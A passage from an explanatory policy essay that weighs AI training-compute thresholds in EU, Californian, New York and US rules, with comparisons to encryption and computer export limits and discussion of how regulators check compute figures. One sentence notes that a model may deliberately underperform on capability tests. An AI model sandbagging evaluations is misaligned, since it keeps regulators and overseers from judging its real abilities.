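To keep covering that capability, the law would have to lower its threshold about 32-fold. That figure depends on how much of the saving comes from hardware. If hardware price-performance doubled only every three years, better methods would account for a factor of 79, and the capability would need 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Image classification is also a single, fairly simple task, so the compute needed for a large language model's abilities may fall at a different rate.

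Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, a 256-fold rise in four years. At that rate, a frontier model that used 10^25 FLOP would have a successor four years later that used 2.6 × 10^27. Cheaper hardware would pay for only a factor of 6.3, so developers would have to spend about 40 times as much. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also attributes the dramatic rise in training costs to developers increasing their use of compute faster than its price fell.

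A fixed threshold can therefore become too low for a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, because more and more ordinary ones cross it. At the same time, it can become too high for a law meant to cover a particular dangerous ability, because developers can reach that ability with less compute. The MTOPS limit only ever went up. Some AI laws let officials revise their thresholds, but those officials would first have to decide which problem to fix.

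Cheaper training helps large developers as well as newcomers. Heim and Pilz point out that the largest developers use the same savings to push further ahead, so they usually gain a capability before anyone else does.

### Capability that the threshold does not count

A developer can also improve a model without adding much to its training compute. One way is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities, but its own training run may stay far below the threshold. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around compute thresholds, along with splitting a training run between places that report separately. The regulators in Ansari's survey rely on developers' own figures and cannot check them independently.

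A model can also gain capability from extra compute at the time of use, by working through a problem at length, trying several answers or using other software before it replies. Writing 100 times as much text before answering uses roughly 100 times as much compute, but none of that counts towards a training threshold.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in 2024, arguing that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that the existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She also noted that no model then in use met the 10^26 FLOP criterion in the 2023 US executive order, so the rule, which was aimed at future models, did nothing about harm from existing ones.

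Some later evidence supports her. *Small models, big threats* (2026), by Puri of the research organisation RAND, collects test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models. The model size needed to score 35% on a set of six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Size is the number of adjustable values in a model, whereas training compute depends roughly on size multiplied by the amount of training text. A model a tenth as large that learns from ten times as much text therefore uses about the same compute. The result shows that capable models now run on cheaper hardware, but not that they need a tenth of the compute to train.

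Puri also estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with small models. Ten older Nvidia V100 chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign in the study. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the work well enough, and acknowledged that nobody had fully proved this.

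These findings support Hooker's claim that a high threshold misses real harms. They are weaker evidence against using a threshold to find the most capable models, because legislators did not choose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to address fraud and fake images. Developers have also kept multiplying their training compute since she wrote, which they would be unlikely to do if it no longer improved their models.

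Limits low enough to catch the small models would also catch ordinary uses of AI. Puri measured several, including predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and all of them needed more compute than the harmful campaigns did.

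## The case that AI compute thresholds can be kept useful

Supporters of compute thresholds agree that any fixed number goes out of date, but argue that a threshold only has to pick out which models deserve a closer look, and that officials can move it as the technology changes. Heim and Koessler make this case most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but think nothing else works as well for a first look, because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

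### Current thresholds and how they can change

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users.

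Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it can do through a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, though tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

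California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish only a high-level report. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what these documents contain.

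The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as a response to the chance that more developers will cross the threshold as computing advances. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), so the state has not yet changed its threshold. The department can only advise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but the final law leaves that to the legislature.

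New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

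### What cheaper hardware does to each limit

Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024, and cite an estimate that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate the same run would cost $3.5 million by the autumn of 2026, but with the same training method it would produce an equally capable model. They therefore suspect that the AI Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies would cross it, giving regulators more to supervise and burdening smaller companies, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising it means accepting more risk.

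This argument holds for each model on its own, but the total risk grows with the number of developers. If each developer has some chance of releasing a dangerous model or having one stolen, doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the chance of at least one such incident. A fixed threshold keeps the new developers under supervision. Under California's revenue test, a company that crosses 10^26 operations only because chips got cheaper has lighter duties until its revenue reaches $500 million a year.

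| Limit | What the number limits | Purpose | What cheap hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key length | Strength of exported encryption | Keep it weak enough for the US government to read | Lets others read it too |
| MTOPS | Speed of exported computers | Keep fast machines from foreign militaries and weapons designers | Brings ordinary PCs under the limit, and lets buyers link slower machines |
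| Training compute | Size of a training run that escapes extra duties | Pick out models for scrutiny | Brings more developers over the threshold |

Key-length limits differ from AI compute thresholds mainly in who could exploit them. A key-length limit kept exported encryption weak enough for the US government to read, which only made sense while the government had far more computing power than anyone else. Cheap hardware let criminals and foreign governments read the same messages, so complying with the limit made a product unsafe.

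Developers can exceed the EU's and California's training thresholds if they accept extra duties. Cheaper hardware therefore brings more models under supervision, and complying does not make a model less safe. The MTOPS limit on computer exports is a closer parallel, because it too covered more and more ordinary products. But a company needed a licence to export a computer that exceeded that limit, while a developer who crosses a training threshold can usually carry on.

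### The threshold as a first filter

Regulators can check a developer's compute figure in two ways, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out in a study for the European Commission's research service. Heim is also one of its authors. One method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved. The other starts from the model:

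training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. The 16,384 chips Meta used would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

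The two methods usually agree within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold mismatch as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. But both figures come from the developer, so a careful liar could make them match. Catching one would take a whistleblower or records from cloud companies, and Erben and colleagues doubt that EU regulators currently have the legal power to demand such records.

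Tests of a model's abilities measure danger more directly than compute does, but nobody can run them before training starts. Developers can also choose tests that suit them, and a model may deliberately underperform. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, and the results of that examination to decide which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

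A threshold that triggers scrutiny does not need to be as accurate as one that triggers a ban, because regulators can correct its mistakes later. Under the AI Act, developers can contest the classification of a harmless model, and the Commission can add a dangerous one that the threshold missed. But wrongly classifying a harmless model still costs its developer money, because the developer must secure the model and reduce its risks as well as report it. A missed dangerous model is harder to notice, because a developer whose model is below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

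The threshold's usefulness also depends on how many models exceed it. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could examine 25 models closely, but probably not 2,007. The Commission's decisions will eventually show how accurate the filter is. Many successful appeals would suggest that it catches too many models, while finding many dangerous models below the threshold would suggest that it misses too many.

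Improvements made after the main training run are a bigger problem for the filter. Heim and Koessler report that these improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the main run's compute. They suggest a safety margin of about tenfold, and expect such improvements to remain too small to make up for a much smaller training run. The AI Act also counts compute used after the main run, but adding 1% barely changes the total.

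Since Heim and Koessler wrote, at least one developer has put much more compute into this stage. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model on this stage. They accept that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly reused old models and improved them with little extra compute, because a threshold low enough to catch the improved models would also catch many ordinary ones. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, when developers were still increasing their training compute.

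### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and lowering it only as a last resort. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act in a similar way, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold should move with the leading models.

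Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain why this might be enough. Like Heim and Pilz, they expect the developers with the most compute to stay ahead as training gets cheaper. Those developers can then use their stronger models to build defences against the weaker ones. If so, an ability that is dangerous when only one company has it may be manageable by the time many do.

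The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, bases its threshold on an absolute level of danger. If any system above a certain level of ability is dangerous, it remains dangerous even when stronger models exist. The institute's 2025 draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. The agreement would allow these limits to be lowered as training methods improved, and would also restrict research into better methods. Because the higher threshold triggers a ban, setting it too high could be disastrous, and setting it too low would stop harmless work.

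The two approaches soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold in December 2023, when EU negotiators reached their final agreement. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, the threshold would have to be 64 times higher by December 2026, or 6.4 × 10^26, to keep its position relative to them. To keep covering the same capabilities, it would have to fall. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, which would lower the threshold to about 2.1 × 10^24, roughly 300 times below the other figure. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would make up for only about 20 months of growth in the largest training runs.

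The right approach depends partly on how quickly defences improve, which may vary by field. A software company can often fix a flaw soon after someone finds it, so a model that finds flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have a better model. A model that helps someone make a new pathogen stays dangerous until there is a vaccine or treatment, even if the leading models are far ahead of it.

This might justify a separate, lower threshold for biology, as in the 2023 executive order. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether that would work. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories. Researchers also know less about how compute affects what these tools can do. Tracking the harm people do with models a year or two behind the leading ones would provide better evidence. If that harm falls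 as defences improve, the case for a threshold that follows the frontier gets stronger.

### Whether officials can keep up

The history of the MTOPS limit suggests that officials can change a threshold often, but also that manufacturers can push them to raise it on thin evidence. European governments that want to help local companies are now pushing for a higher AI compute threshold. Since Erben and colleagues also recommend a higher threshold, a rise alone would not show whether the Commission had followed the evidence or the lobbying. The Commission's published reasons would be more informative, as would any decision to lower the threshold when tests found dangerous abilities in smaller models.

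Slow updating is a clearer weakness. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether the executive order's thresholds needed updating, and Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's twice a year. The EU's threshold had not changed by July 2026, more than two and a half years after the final agreement. California will probably be slower still, because the legislature has to pass any change that the Department of Technology recommends. The Reason Foundation questions whether the department's annual reviews can keep the law up to date. The legislature's response to the first recommendations, in 2027, will be an early test.

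An automatic rule could avoid these delays, for instance by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues object that developers could not plan ahead, that a leading company could influence the threshold through what it disclosed, and that the rule would ignore improvements in training methods. They prefer a permanent expert body that watches the technology continuously and publishes the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. At the current rate of growth, a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for training runs doubling in size before the next review.

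### Chips and software

Encryption was hard to control partly because it is software, which people can copy or write in another country. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the Internet and genetic engineering. He distinguished governing physical assets, such as nuclear material, from governing things people can copy.

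Large training runs are closer to the physical kind. They need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and Ansari reports that three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated the production of advanced logic chips in 2023. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from its power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

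US chip export controls offer some evidence that officials can write a workable technical limit. According to Aarne and Petrie, buyers found legal ways around the first version of the controls, but turned to smuggling after the government tightened its definition of restricted chips in October 2023. They conclude that the new definition covered the right chips, but the smuggling shows the controls still needed better enforcement.

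The physical advantage may not last. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across several continents. Someone could also hide a training run by splitting it between cloud companies. For example, someone could in theory have trained BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, in 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Splitting a run at the EU threshold the same way would take 1,000 jobs. Ansari thinks that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep improving.

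Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on large numbers of home computers. The best evidence will be the gap between the largest model trained over ordinary Internet connections and the largest trained in a data centre, which would support their view if it holds steady and Ansari's if it shrinks.

Chips that count their own operations would make hidden runs harder, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If chipmakers started now, the chips would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest.

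Even complete control of chips would cover only training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, people can copy them as easily as encryption software, and nobody can recall them. Regulators who use a compute threshold to find dangerous models therefore have to act before the weights are released.
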